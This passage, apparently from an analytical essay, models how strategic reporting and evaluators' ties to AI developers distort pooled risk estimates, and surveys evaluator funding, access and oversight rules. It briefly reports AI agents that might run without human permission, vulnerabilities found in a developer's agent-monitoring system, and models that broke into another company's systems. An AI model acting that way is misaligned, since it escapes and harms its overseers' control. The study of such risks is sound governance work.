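On a panel of 100, the phantom values run from 1 to 99 percent in steps of one point, so even small beliefs can have phantom values below them. Suppose 90 evaluators believe the risk is 1 percent and 10 believe it is 20 percent. The average of their beliefs is 2.9 percent, as it was for the panel of five. The list has 199 entries, so the median is the 100th. The 90 low beliefs and the phantom value of 1 percent take up the first 91 places, and the phantom values from 2 to 10 percent take up the next nine, so the equilibrium estimate is 10 percent.

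This estimate is the average of ten reports of 100 percent and ninety reports of 0. The ten worried evaluators would like to double it but can't report more than 100 percent, and the other ninety would like to lower it but can't report less than 0. The estimate doesn't depend on how worried the ten are, as long as their beliefs stay above 10 percent. If they all came to believe that the risk was 90 percent, the sincere average would rise to 9.9 percent and the strategic estimate would not change. If five of the other ninety joined them in reporting 100 percent, however, the estimate would rise to 15 percent.

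In a large panel, the pooled estimate equals the share of evaluators who believe the risk is higher than that estimate. Here, 10 percent of the panel believe the risk is above 10 percent. The rule follows from the inequality in the proof, because a/n and b/n are almost equal when few evaluators hold a belief exactly equal to P. Brown and Lin found the same rule for the outsider's share of the money at a racetrack. To find the estimate on a graph, one can plot, for each level of risk, the share of evaluators who believe the risk is higher. The curve falls as the level rises, and the estimate is the point where the share equals the level.

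How far can this be from the sincere average? Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, derived limits for large groups. If the average belief is μ, the strategic estimate P lies between

1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ

The upper limit comes from the rule for large panels. When the estimate is P, a share P of the evaluators put the risk at P or higher, so the average belief is at least P × P. The estimate comes closest to this limit when those evaluators put the risk barely above P and everyone else puts it at zero. The lower limit comes from the highest average belief that is consistent with an estimate of P, which occurs when a share P of the panel is certain of harm and everyone else puts the risk at P. That average is 2P − P², and solving for P gives the formula.

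An average belief of 1 percent is therefore compatible with strategic estimates from 0.5 to 10 percent. With an average belief of 0.01 percent, the estimate could be as high as 1 percent, a hundred times the average. The median of sincere beliefs is at most twice their average, because half the panel hold beliefs at least as high as the median. Renault and Trannoy consider the distortion less of a problem when the average is close to 0, since the possible gap in percentage points shrinks. They add in a footnote that the possible ratio of the estimate to the average grows without limit. The ratio is probably the better measure for decisions about serious harm, because a regulator could reasonably accept a 0.01 percent chance of disaster and refuse a 1 percent chance, though the two differ by less than a percentage point.

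These are worst cases, and the actual result depends on how beliefs are distributed. In the panel of 100 above, an average belief of 2.9 percent gives limits of about 1.5 and 17 percent, and the estimate of 10 percent is near the middle of that range.

### Unequal weights and a cap on reports

Renault and Trannoy's 2005 paper is about protecting minorities. Under majority voting on a number, such as the share of a school budget that goes to Catholic schools, the median voter gets their way and a minority may get nothing. If the result is instead the average of the votes, as in some tax systems, every vote affects it. In France, firms choose which institutions receive their training tax, so the final division is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much tax each one pays. Most firms, especially small ones, give everything to one institution. Renault and Trannoy regard this as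 consistent with their prediction of extreme votes, though small firms may just want to avoid extra paperwork. In a laboratory test they mention, the results fell between the sincere and the strategic prediction.

Their theorem requires only that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite result and, on either side of it, likes results less the further away they are. A person may mind an estimate that is too low much more than one that is too high. Preferences in the reporting game are single-peaked for any of the risk-averse utilities that Chambers and colleagues consider, so log utility is not essential when there are only two outcomes. With square-root utility, the five evaluators would still push the estimate to 8 percent.

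The theorem also allows unequal weights and a cap c, the highest report that anyone may submit. Rank the evaluators from the highest target to the lowest, b₁ to bₙ, and let Wₖ be the combined weight of the first k. The equilibrium estimate is then

median(b₁, …, bₙ, cW₁, …, cWₙ₋₁)

With equal weights and no cap, cWₖ is k/n, and the formula is the same as in Proposition 4. The formula holds unless the cap is below the lowest target, in which case everyone reports the cap and the estimate equals the cap.

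The proof hardly changes. Evaluators with targets above P now report c, and those with targets below P report 0. Weights replace head counts, so the inequality becomes

c × (weight of targets above P) ≤ P ≤ c × (weight of targets at or above P)

Only one value of P can satisfy it. Suppose two values did. Everyone whose target is at or above the higher value would also be strictly above the lower value. The lower value would then have to be at least as large as the higher one, which is impossible.

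Renault and Trannoy also give a way to find the estimate by hand. Their method adds up the evaluators' weights one at a time, from the most worried evaluator down, and stops as soon as the total multiplied by c is at least as large as the next evaluator's target. The estimate is the smaller of this product and the target of the last evaluator added.

Giving E less weight lowers the estimate only once E's weight is below 8 percent. If E's weight falls from 20 to 10 percent and the other evaluators share the rest, E reports 80 percent instead of 40, and the estimate is still 8 percent. At a weight of 5 percent, E reports 100 percent and the estimate is 5 percent, while the sincere average would be about 1.9 percent. Shifting weight among A, B, C and D makes no difference, since they all report 0.

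A cap works more directly because it limits how far anyone can exaggerate. With equal weights and a cap of 10 percent, the values cWₖ are 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent. The nine entries in order are

0.5, 1, 2, 2, **3**, 4, 6, 8, 8

and the estimate falls from 8 to 3 percent. E reports the maximum of 10 percent, which on its own produces an average of only 2 percent. D thinks this is too low and reports 5 percent, which brings the estimate to D's own target. A, B and C still report 0. Other caps give these results:

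| Cap (percent) | D's report | E's report | Pooled estimate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A cap of 40 percent or more has no effect. A cap of 10 percent brings the estimate to exactly 3 percent, close to the sincere average of 2.9 percent, and would not have restricted any of the five sincere reports. The frontier model still just fails the regulator's test at that estimate. But choosing a cap this well requires knowing roughly what the evaluators believe, which the planner in the paper's model does not know.

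A cap can also hide a real danger. If all five evaluators believed the risk was 30 percent, a 10 percent cap would still hold the estimate at 10 percent. Renault and Trannoy acknowledge that a cap makes some results impossible even when everyone wants them. In the tax systems they describe, a cap limits how much money a church can receive, and a result that is too low may be tolerable. In a safety assessment, a cap set too low would understate the risk when it is high, which is when a warning matters most.

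### What a report of 0 reveals

C does not depend on the developer, believes that the risk is 2 percent, and wants the pooled estimate to be accurate. In equilibrium, C reports 0. An evaluator who believed the risk was 8 percent, but whose target was close to zero because of a contract with the developer, would also report 0. So would a sincere evaluator who thought the model was harmless. The three reports are identical, and a regulator who looked for ties by singling out the lowest reports would accuse A, B, C and D, none of whom has ties to the developer.

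High reports are no easier to interpret. E reports 40 percent while believing 8, and ten members of the panel of 100 report certainty while believing 20 percent. D believes 3 percent throughout but reports 3 percent when sincere, 7 percent partway through the adjustment, 0 in equilibrium, and 5 percent when there is a cap of 10.

A regulator who was sure that all five evaluators were playing the equilibrium could also infer that the estimate of 8 percent is E's target and that the other four targets are no higher. The regulator could not tell from the reports exactly what those four targets are, or whether any of them differs from the evaluator's belief. To find out whether an evaluator is tied, the regulator has to look at the evaluator's funding, contracts and access to the model.

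## How evaluators depend on developers

An evaluator can depend on a developer without receiving any money from it. It may need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, or it may employ people who hope to work for the developer. Any such tie gives the evaluator a stake in the pooled estimate, which can move its target away from its belief. The target usually moves down, though several ties can also move it up.

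| Tie | What it consists of | Likely pull on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer pays for the evaluation, whatever the finding | Down, if the evaluator hopes for another contract |
| Contingent payment | The amount depends on the finding | Down, if a low estimate earns more |
| Staff donations | The developer's employees give their own money to the evaluator | Down or up, depending on what the donors want |
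| Free computing credits | The developer lets the evaluator run its models at no charge | Down, if the credits might stop |
| Equity | The evaluator or its staff own shares in the developer | Down (up for shares in a competitor) |
| Career movement | Staff used to work for the developer, or hope to | Down for a future job, either way for a past one |
| Access | The developer decides what the evaluator may see, and can change its mind | Down |
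| Control over publication | The developer can block or edit what the evaluator publishes | Little direct pull, but it changes what others get to read |

### Fees, donations, credits and shares

An evaluator on a flat fee is paid the same whatever it finds, but the prospect of renewal still gives it a reason to want a lower estimate. Suppose an evaluator earns £200,000 a year from a developer and thinks an alarming estimate would cut the chance of renewal from 90 to 50 percent. Such an estimate would cost it £80,000 on average, even though the contract doesn't mention findings. A contingent payment, such as a bonus if the model passes, makes the financial penalty explicit in the contract.

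Outsiders can seldom check for either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. For the same reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, had to judge independence from outward signs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that an outside evaluation typically happens because a developer agrees to one or commissions and pays for one, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

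Two of the best-known evaluators have so far avoided fees from developers. One of them, METR, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It gets most of its money from foundations and individual donors, and it has a small contract from the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

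Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, does accept donations from AI developers' employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, 6 percent of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees. The employees gave their own money without restrictions, and the companies gave nothing. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them, but Transluce had not yet done any.

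Transluce would lose almost a third of its income without the Anthropic donors. It is harder to tell what the donors want. Those who own shares in their employer have a reason to dislike a finding that delays a release, but people who fund an organisation that scrutinises their own employer probably want the scrutiny, and some may give because AI worries them. Because the companies are rivals, money from Anthropic employees might also pull Transluce's target down for an Anthropic model and up for an OpenAI one. Transluce counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave, so the 38 percent would exclude a gift from someone who had left the month before and kept their shares.

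Some evaluators receive free credits to use developers' models. Developers normally charge by the token, a small unit of text, and long tests of AI agents use many tokens. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from developers but does not give their value. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect more than one assessment. Credits probably make an evaluator less dependent on a developer than a fee of the same value would, because they cannot pay salaries and an evaluator that lost them could buy access to any model on public sale. Transluce also accepts free credits and discloses them in the research they support.

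An evaluator who holds shares in a developer owns part of the company whose product is under test. Someone with £500,000 in shares loses £25,000 if a blocked release lowers the price by 5 percent. Transluce, as an organisation, holds no shares in AI developers. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, whether directly or through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

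An AI company can also own a stake in an evaluator. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Such an investor might welcome bad news about OpenAI, which would raise the target, or it might equally prefer that nobody alarm regulators about the industry as a whole. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

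### Past and future jobs

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that METR has to compete directly with developers for staff, because assessing a developer's safety arguments requires people who know how it trains its models. METR's *Careers* page offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

The prospect of a job lowers a target for much the same reason as the prospect of a contract, except that the individual evaluator is the one who gains. The organisation may have no stake in the outcome, and its accounts will show no conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman found a case in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The question on the assessment's checklist was whether any evaluation staff worked for the developer at the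 same time, and METR could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman's source is the assessment's own disclosures section, so METR seems to have volunteered more than the checklist required.

A past job is harder to interpret. Former employees may still have friends at the company or shares in it, and may accept its safety arguments more readily than an outsider would. But some leave because they disagree with their employer. METR's founder left OpenAI in 2022, partly out of a belief that a neutral third party should develop AI evaluations, and told TIME about being one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Such a person could easily have a higher target than an outsider. Former employees also know where to look for problems, so their beliefs are better informed, whatever their targets.

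### Access and the right to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's cooperation to have anything to evaluate. METR has been unusually open about how this dependence affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information. METR examined whether the companies' own AI agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make the operation highly robust against countermeasures.

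The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR describes as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They did have other rights:

- Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Each company could remove or anonymise confidential information about itself, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
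- Each company saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced its offer of a silent exit and made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This account is direct evidence that access affects what an evaluator chooses to write, though METR stands by its conclusions and nothing in the account suggests that they would have been different under other terms.

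A separate problem is that a company with something to hide could leave unnoticed. The remaining companies may then look safer than the industry as a whole, even if the evaluator is honest about them. A developer that chooses its evaluators can similarly change a pool's estimate by excluding some of them. In the example of the five evaluators, refusing access to E would lower the sincere average from 2.9 to about 1.6 percent without anyone changing a report.

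Developers' control over publication has loosened since METR first worked with them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement, and that METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found. The debate has since moved to evaluators who work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved.

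In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and both companies endorsed the evaluators' editorial freedom. By mid-October both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks and noted that the talks were changing quickly. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. The fear is reasonable, but the information a company most wants to protect can also show how risky a model is.

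One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but leave each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. For example, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks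 a lot like contract work.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

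Terms like these mainly affect the evidence that reaches everyone else, and have little effect on the evaluator's target. A developer would find it hard to justify removing a bare probability, since it contains no trade secret. But a regulator who receives a figure of 8 percent without the evidence behind it will have trouble defending it if the developer objects. An evaluator who foresees this may settle for a figure that the publishable evidence supports.

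### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. METR helped write it and has started to use it, as have Transluce and SecureBio. Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. For each evaluation, it must also disclose potential conflicts, partly by answering a checklist.

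Bak-Coleman considers the checklist far too narrow. Its question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. The ban on control applies to the developer under evaluation but not to its competitors, whose shareholdings the evaluator only has to disclose. Donors to an evaluator can keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman shows how these gaps combine with a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, runs his organisation on money from their father's charity, and receives a generous job offer from the sister's company while assessing it. No specific question in the checklist covers any of these ties.

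These objections concern the standard's minimum requirements, which an evaluator can exceed, as METR did when it disclosed the job talks. The standard also does little to address the hope of future access, which Bak-Coleman lists among its weaknesses. It is much easier for an evaluator to disclose the size of a shareholding than how much it would mind losing future access.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, addresses evaluators' dependence on developers. The signatories ask for protection against retaliation by developers, including funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident of their income after an unflattering finding. They also want developers to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Under the letter's conditions,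 evaluators would keep full editorial control, subject only to a time-limited process for removing sensitive material. They would accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the developer. The last condition is the hardest for a large consulting firm to meet, because it can earn much more from a client's other projects than from evaluating its models.

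The letter has no legal force. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo, would go further and make the disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. They want standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

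### What the law asks of auditors

Governments have begun to require or encourage outside audits, but they have said less about who should pay for them. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November agreements with the four evaluators as a way to keep its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers that claim plausible. The pledge therefore seems to leave developers free to choose their own evaluators.

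Illinois law SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, for an "independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements, in a clause quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Because the developer itself hires the auditor, the audit can create the same tie to future contracts that makes a flat fee a problem. The auditor also checks compliance, whereas a panel of evaluators is asked to estimate risk. The law requires developers, for example, to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could find that a developer complies in full and still believe that its model has an 8 percent chance of causing serious harm.

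Other laws focus on who may call themselves independent. Kalkar and colleagues describe California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, which lets organisations apply for official recognition as AI verifiers if they can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require developers to use a recognised verifier. A bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. The European code of practice commits its signatories to using "adequately qualified independent external evaluators".

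### Critics and defenders

Disclosure rules deal with one evaluator at a time, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the problem lies in the whole network, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluation organisations, and staff move freely among all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if such a chain linked oil companies to an environmental inspector, and whether a charity in the middle really cuts off the influence. METR's own conflict policy includes a similar test, which requires staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

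Bak-Coleman's map of these connections shows who has funded and employed whom, but it does not show that any finding came out lower as a result. Bak-Coleman says the argument concerns the structure and its legitimacy, not anyone's personal intentions. Common funders matter most for a pooled estimate, because if several evaluators rely on the same few donors, their targets may all shift in the same direction, and averaging will not cancel the shift.

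Curi (2026), in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for these ties and for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to a man who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that the husband joined after the investigation had ended, and METR has pointed out that it takes no funding from the developers. AI companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judge what the models can do.

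Evaluators argue that they can learn much more about a model by accepting some dependence on its developer in return for access. Someone with no connection to the developer can have a target equal to their belief and still hold a poor belief, because they have never seen the model's training data or spoken to the people who built it. Evaluators also argue that disclosure and editorial control keep the drawbacks of dependence acceptable. That is plausible for a written report, where readers can judge the evidence for themselves, but less convincing for a single probability. Editorial control stops the developer from changing an evaluator's figure, but the evaluator can still choose a lower one. A regulator who learns from a disclosure that 32 percent of an evaluator's income comes from a developer's employees still can't tell whether to correct the evaluator's report by half a percentage point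 or by five, or in which direction.

Of the two political complaints, closeness to the developers suggests a target below the evaluator's belief, while closeness to effective altruism suggests one above it. METR's stated mission is to find evidence that helps the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems. Some of its donors presumably give because they share that worry, and an evaluator that kept finding negligible risk might struggle to persuade them that its work was urgent. This does not mean that METR exaggerates risks, any more than free tokens mean that it plays them down. But an evaluator that depends on worried donors for money and on a developer for access may face pressure in both directions, and nobody can tell from a list of funders which is stronger.

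## Tied evaluators inside the model

We can use the reporting game to work out how a shift of a given size in an evaluator's target would change the pooled estimate, even without knowing how far a tie moves that target. The game as Chambers and colleagues set it up has no tied evaluators, because everyone on the panel shares the same goal. The paper assumes this partly to isolate the problem of combining beliefs. It also cites a 1995 theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin about groups whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes. If such a group always follows its members' unanimous preferences and chooses as consistently as one rational person would, then one member must be a dictator. The theorem limits how well any group decision can represent a panel with tied members. But such a panel can still play the reporting game, and we can work out how by making a small change to the payoffs.

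### How a tie moves the target

An untied evaluator with belief p has the payoff p ln P + (1 − p) ln(1 − P), where P is the pooled estimate. Suppose the developer's payoff is ln(1 − P). In the budget model, 1 − P is the wealth that society will have if no harm occurs, so this is the payoff of someone who cares only about that outcome. It is highest when the pooled estimate is zero. Chambers and colleagues do not include such a party, but it is easy to add one. Let a tied evaluator give weight t to the developer's payoff and weight 1 − t to their own:

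(1 − t)[p ln P + (1 − p) ln(1 − P)] + t ln(1 − P)

Collecting the terms gives

(1 − t)p ln P + [1 − (1 − t)p] ln(1 − P)

This is the payoff of an untied evaluator whose belief is (1 − t)p, so the tied evaluator's target is (1 − t)p. The target equals the belief when t = 0 and is zero when t = 1, which we can call a full tie. If E believes the risk is 8 percent and gives the developer's payoff a weight of one half, E's target is 4 percent.

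The weight t describes what the evaluator cares about and need not match any figure in its financial accounts. An organisation that gets 30 percent of its income from a developer's employees could have a t of 0.3, 0.01, or zero.

Using ln(1 − P) simplifies the algebra, but other payoffs give similar results. If the developer's payoff instead falls linearly as P rises, and E adds −P to their own payoff, E's target is 4.1 percent, almost the same as with a weight of one half on the logarithm. A payoff that jumps at a release threshold would behave differently.

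A tied evaluator acts just like an untied one with a lower belief, so the results of the original game carry over. The evaluator corresponds to a racetrack bettor who believes the chance of harm is (1 − t)p. With two outcomes, the median formula still gives the equilibrium estimate, with targets in place of beliefs. The theorem therefore holds without a common goal, but ties change what its result means. When no one is tied and all beliefs are low, the equilibrium estimate is some evaluator's honest opinion. If E is half tied, however, the five evaluators settle on 4 percent, which none of them believes. They would also settle on 4 percent if E believed 4 percent and had no tie, or believed 16 percent and had a t of 0.75.

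Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, start from targets and never ask where they come from. Each participant wants the average as close as possible to some number, which may even lie outside the range of permitted reports. The paper proves that an equilibrium always exists, because a single quantity keeps track of everyone's incentives. For a linear pool this quantity is

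P² − 2(w₁b₁r₁ + … + wₙbₙrₙ)

where wᵢ, bᵢ and rᵢ are evaluator i's weight, target and report. When an evaluator changes their report, the quantity changes by exactly as much as the square of the distance between P and that evaluator's target. Every improvement for one evaluator therefore lowers the same quantity, even if it makes things worse for the others, and the panel is in equilibrium when the quantity is as low as it can go. At that point the reports follow the familiar pattern: if all the targets differ, at most one report is not at an extreme.

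### One tied evaluator on a sincere panel

Unlike other strategic evaluators, a fully tied evaluator doesn't need to know what the rest of the panel will report, because a report of 0 is always best for the developer. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for participants who only want to push the result in some direction. It is therefore quite plausible that the tied members of a panel would report 0 while everyone else reports sincerely.

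On such a panel, an evaluator with weight w and belief p normally contributes wp to the pooled estimate. The evaluator can lower the estimate by at most wp, by reporting 0, or raise it by at most w(1 − p), by reporting 100 percent. C has a weight of one fifth and a belief of 2 percent, so C can lower the estimate by at most 0.4 points but could raise it by as much as 19.6.

E contributes 1.6 of the estimate's 2.9 points, so if E reports 0, the estimate falls to 1.3 percent, less than half its original value. If A, B, C and D all report 0 and E is sincere, the estimate falls only to 1.6 percent, so the developer would gain more from a full tie to E than from full ties to the other four together.

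A partly tied evaluator who wants to hit their target may not report a low number. If the others are sincere, their reports add up to 6.5 percent, and E's best report is 33.5 − 40t percent. When t is about 0.64, E reports 8 percent, which is E's actual belief. E reports 0 only when t is above about 0.84. So a regulator who knew E's belief and saw that E's report matched it could still be wrong to conclude that the tie had made no difference.

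The other evaluators can also offset some of the effect of a tied evaluator's report. Suppose E is fully tied and reports 0, and D notices. If A, B and C remain sincere, D can bring the estimate back up to 3 percent, D's own target, by reporting 11.5 percent. A single alert evaluator can usually make up for low reports, because an evaluator whose belief is small can report far above it. A very high report can't be fully offset, however. If A reported 100 percent, perhaps because of shares in a rival company, the estimate would be at least 20 percent even if everyone else reported 0.

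*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies a harsher version of the same situation. Its honest experts report whether their evidence points to a high or a low chance of some event. The adversaries know the truth and the honest reports, can collude, and may push the result either way. The paper measures how much worse an aggregation rule does than someone who knew how the honest experts' evidence fitted together, in the worst case. For the best rule, this loss depends on the share of adversaries rather than their number, and grows roughly in proportion to that share when it is small. Averaging sincere and tied reports follows a similar pattern. If evaluators with a tenth of the total weight report 0, the estimate falls by a tenth of their average belief, however many of them there are. On a small panel, the shift also depends on which evaluators are tied, because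 E and A have equal weights but very different beliefs.

### When everyone is strategic

If all five evaluators play the equilibrium, the estimate is the highest target on the panel, provided that no target is above 20 percent. Without ties it is 8 percent. Full ties then have these effects:

| Fully tied evaluators | Estimate if the others are sincere (percent) | Estimate if all are strategic (percent) |
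|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 8 |
| A | 2.8 | 8 |
| A, B, C and D | 1.6 | 8 |
| E | 1.3 | 3 |
| D and E | 0.7 | 2 |
| C, D and E | 0.3 | 1 |
| All five | 0 | 0 |

The developer cannot move the strategic estimate by tying A, B, C and D, however tightly. All four already report 0 because they think 8 percent is too high, and a tie only gives them another reason to do so. Once E is fully tied, D has the highest target and holds the estimate at 3 percent by reporting 15. To lower it further, the developer has to tie the remaining evaluators in descending order of belief, starting with D.

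A partial tie to E also lowers the estimate. E's target is 8(1 − t) percent, and the estimate equals that target until it reaches D's target of 3 percent. A t of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 7.2 percent. A t of 0.625 lowers it to 3 percent, and a stronger tie lowers it no further.

In general, a tie changes the estimate only if it moves a target off the current estimate or across it. A tie to E can change the estimate because E's target equals it. Chambers and colleagues prove a related property, recursive invariance, for any number of outcomes. Under this property, the equilibrium estimate does not change if everyone's belief moves part of the way towards it. With two outcomes, the targets can also move further away from the estimate without affecting it.

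Raising the estimate takes much less weight than lowering it. Suppose A gives a weight of 0.1 to a party whose payoff is ln P and who therefore wants the highest possible estimate. By the same algebra as before, A's target becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.45 percent. This is above E's target, so A now sets the estimate. The logarithm exaggerates the contrast because ln P rises very steeply near zero. But if A added P to their payoff, as E subtracted it earlier, A's target would still rise from 0.5 to about 7 percent. A donor who wants alarming results, or a competitor who wants to delay a rival's model, may therefore have more influence over a small strategic panel than the developer does.

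Such opposing pressures do not necessarily cancel out. Renault and Trannoy show that the weighted average is the only rule that satisfies a few technical conditions and a cancellation property: if one person's opinion rises and another's falls by the same amount, the result does not change. The sincere average has this property, but the equilibrium estimate does not. If one tie lowers E's target from 8 to 6 percent and another raises D's from 3 to 5 percent, the mean target is still 2.9 percent, but the equilibrium estimate falls from 8 to 6 percent.

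Taking weight away from tied evaluators also has a limited effect, because an evaluator whose report counts for less will exaggerate more. Li and colleagues find that if evaluators know only their own targets, each point of difference in the target changes the report of an evaluator with weight w by 1/w points, as long as the report stays within the permitted range. With equal weights, that is five points on a panel of five and a hundred on a panel of a hundred.

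### A hundred evaluators

No single evaluator on a large panel matters as much as E. In the earlier panel of 100, 90 evaluators believe the risk is 1 percent and 10 believe it is 20 percent. Those ten keep the strategic estimate at 10 percent by reporting 100 percent. If the developer fully ties five of them, only five reports of 100 percent remain, and the estimate falls by one point per tie, to 5 percent. If everyone else were sincere, the same five ties would lower the estimate only from 2.9 to 1.9 percent.

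Weak ties may have no effect on the estimate here. With a t of 0.4, the ten alarmed evaluators would each have a target of 12 percent, so they would still find an estimate of 10 percent too low and report 100 percent. The estimate starts to fall only when t passes one half and their targets drop below 10 percent. The developer also gains nothing from ties to the other 90 evaluators, even if all of them are fully tied.

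A party that wants a higher estimate can again produce a larger shift with less influence over the evaluators. If five of the 90 gave a weight of 0.15 to the payoff ln P, their targets would rise from 1 to almost 16 percent. They would then join the ten in reporting 100 percent, and the estimate would rise to 15 percent.

### A panel of specialists

Ties have a different effect on the earlier panel, where five evaluators each fear a different disaster and their strategic reports produce a total of 9.3 percent. If the evaluator who fears a biological disaster becomes fully tied, the total falls to 7.5 percent. The estimate for a biological disaster falls to zero, because nobody else on the panel thought it was possible. Sincere reports from the other four would not raise it, since they would also be zero.

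With a single question about serious harm, a tie matters most when it affects the evaluator with the highest belief. When the panel divides the question among specialists, any specialist can be the only one keeping an estimate from falling. A regulator who relies on the total could easily miss the disappearance of a whole category of risk from the estimate, because the total falls only from 9.3 to 7.5 percent.

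### Choosing who sits on the panel

A developer that can keep E off the panel gets most or all of the effect of a full tie without having to pay an evaluator, rely on their cooperation, or worry that they will later disclose the arrangement. If the four remaining evaluators are strategic, the highest belief is D's, and the estimate is 3 percent, the same as with a fully tied E. If they are sincere, the estimate is 1.6 percent, compared with 1.3 percent when E stays on the panel and reports 0.

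A conflict-of-interest policy would also fail to detect this, because every remaining evaluator could be financially independent and report exactly what they believe. The bias comes from choosing people whose honest risk estimates are low. A developer could often do this from public information, since evaluators publish papers and risk reports under their own names.

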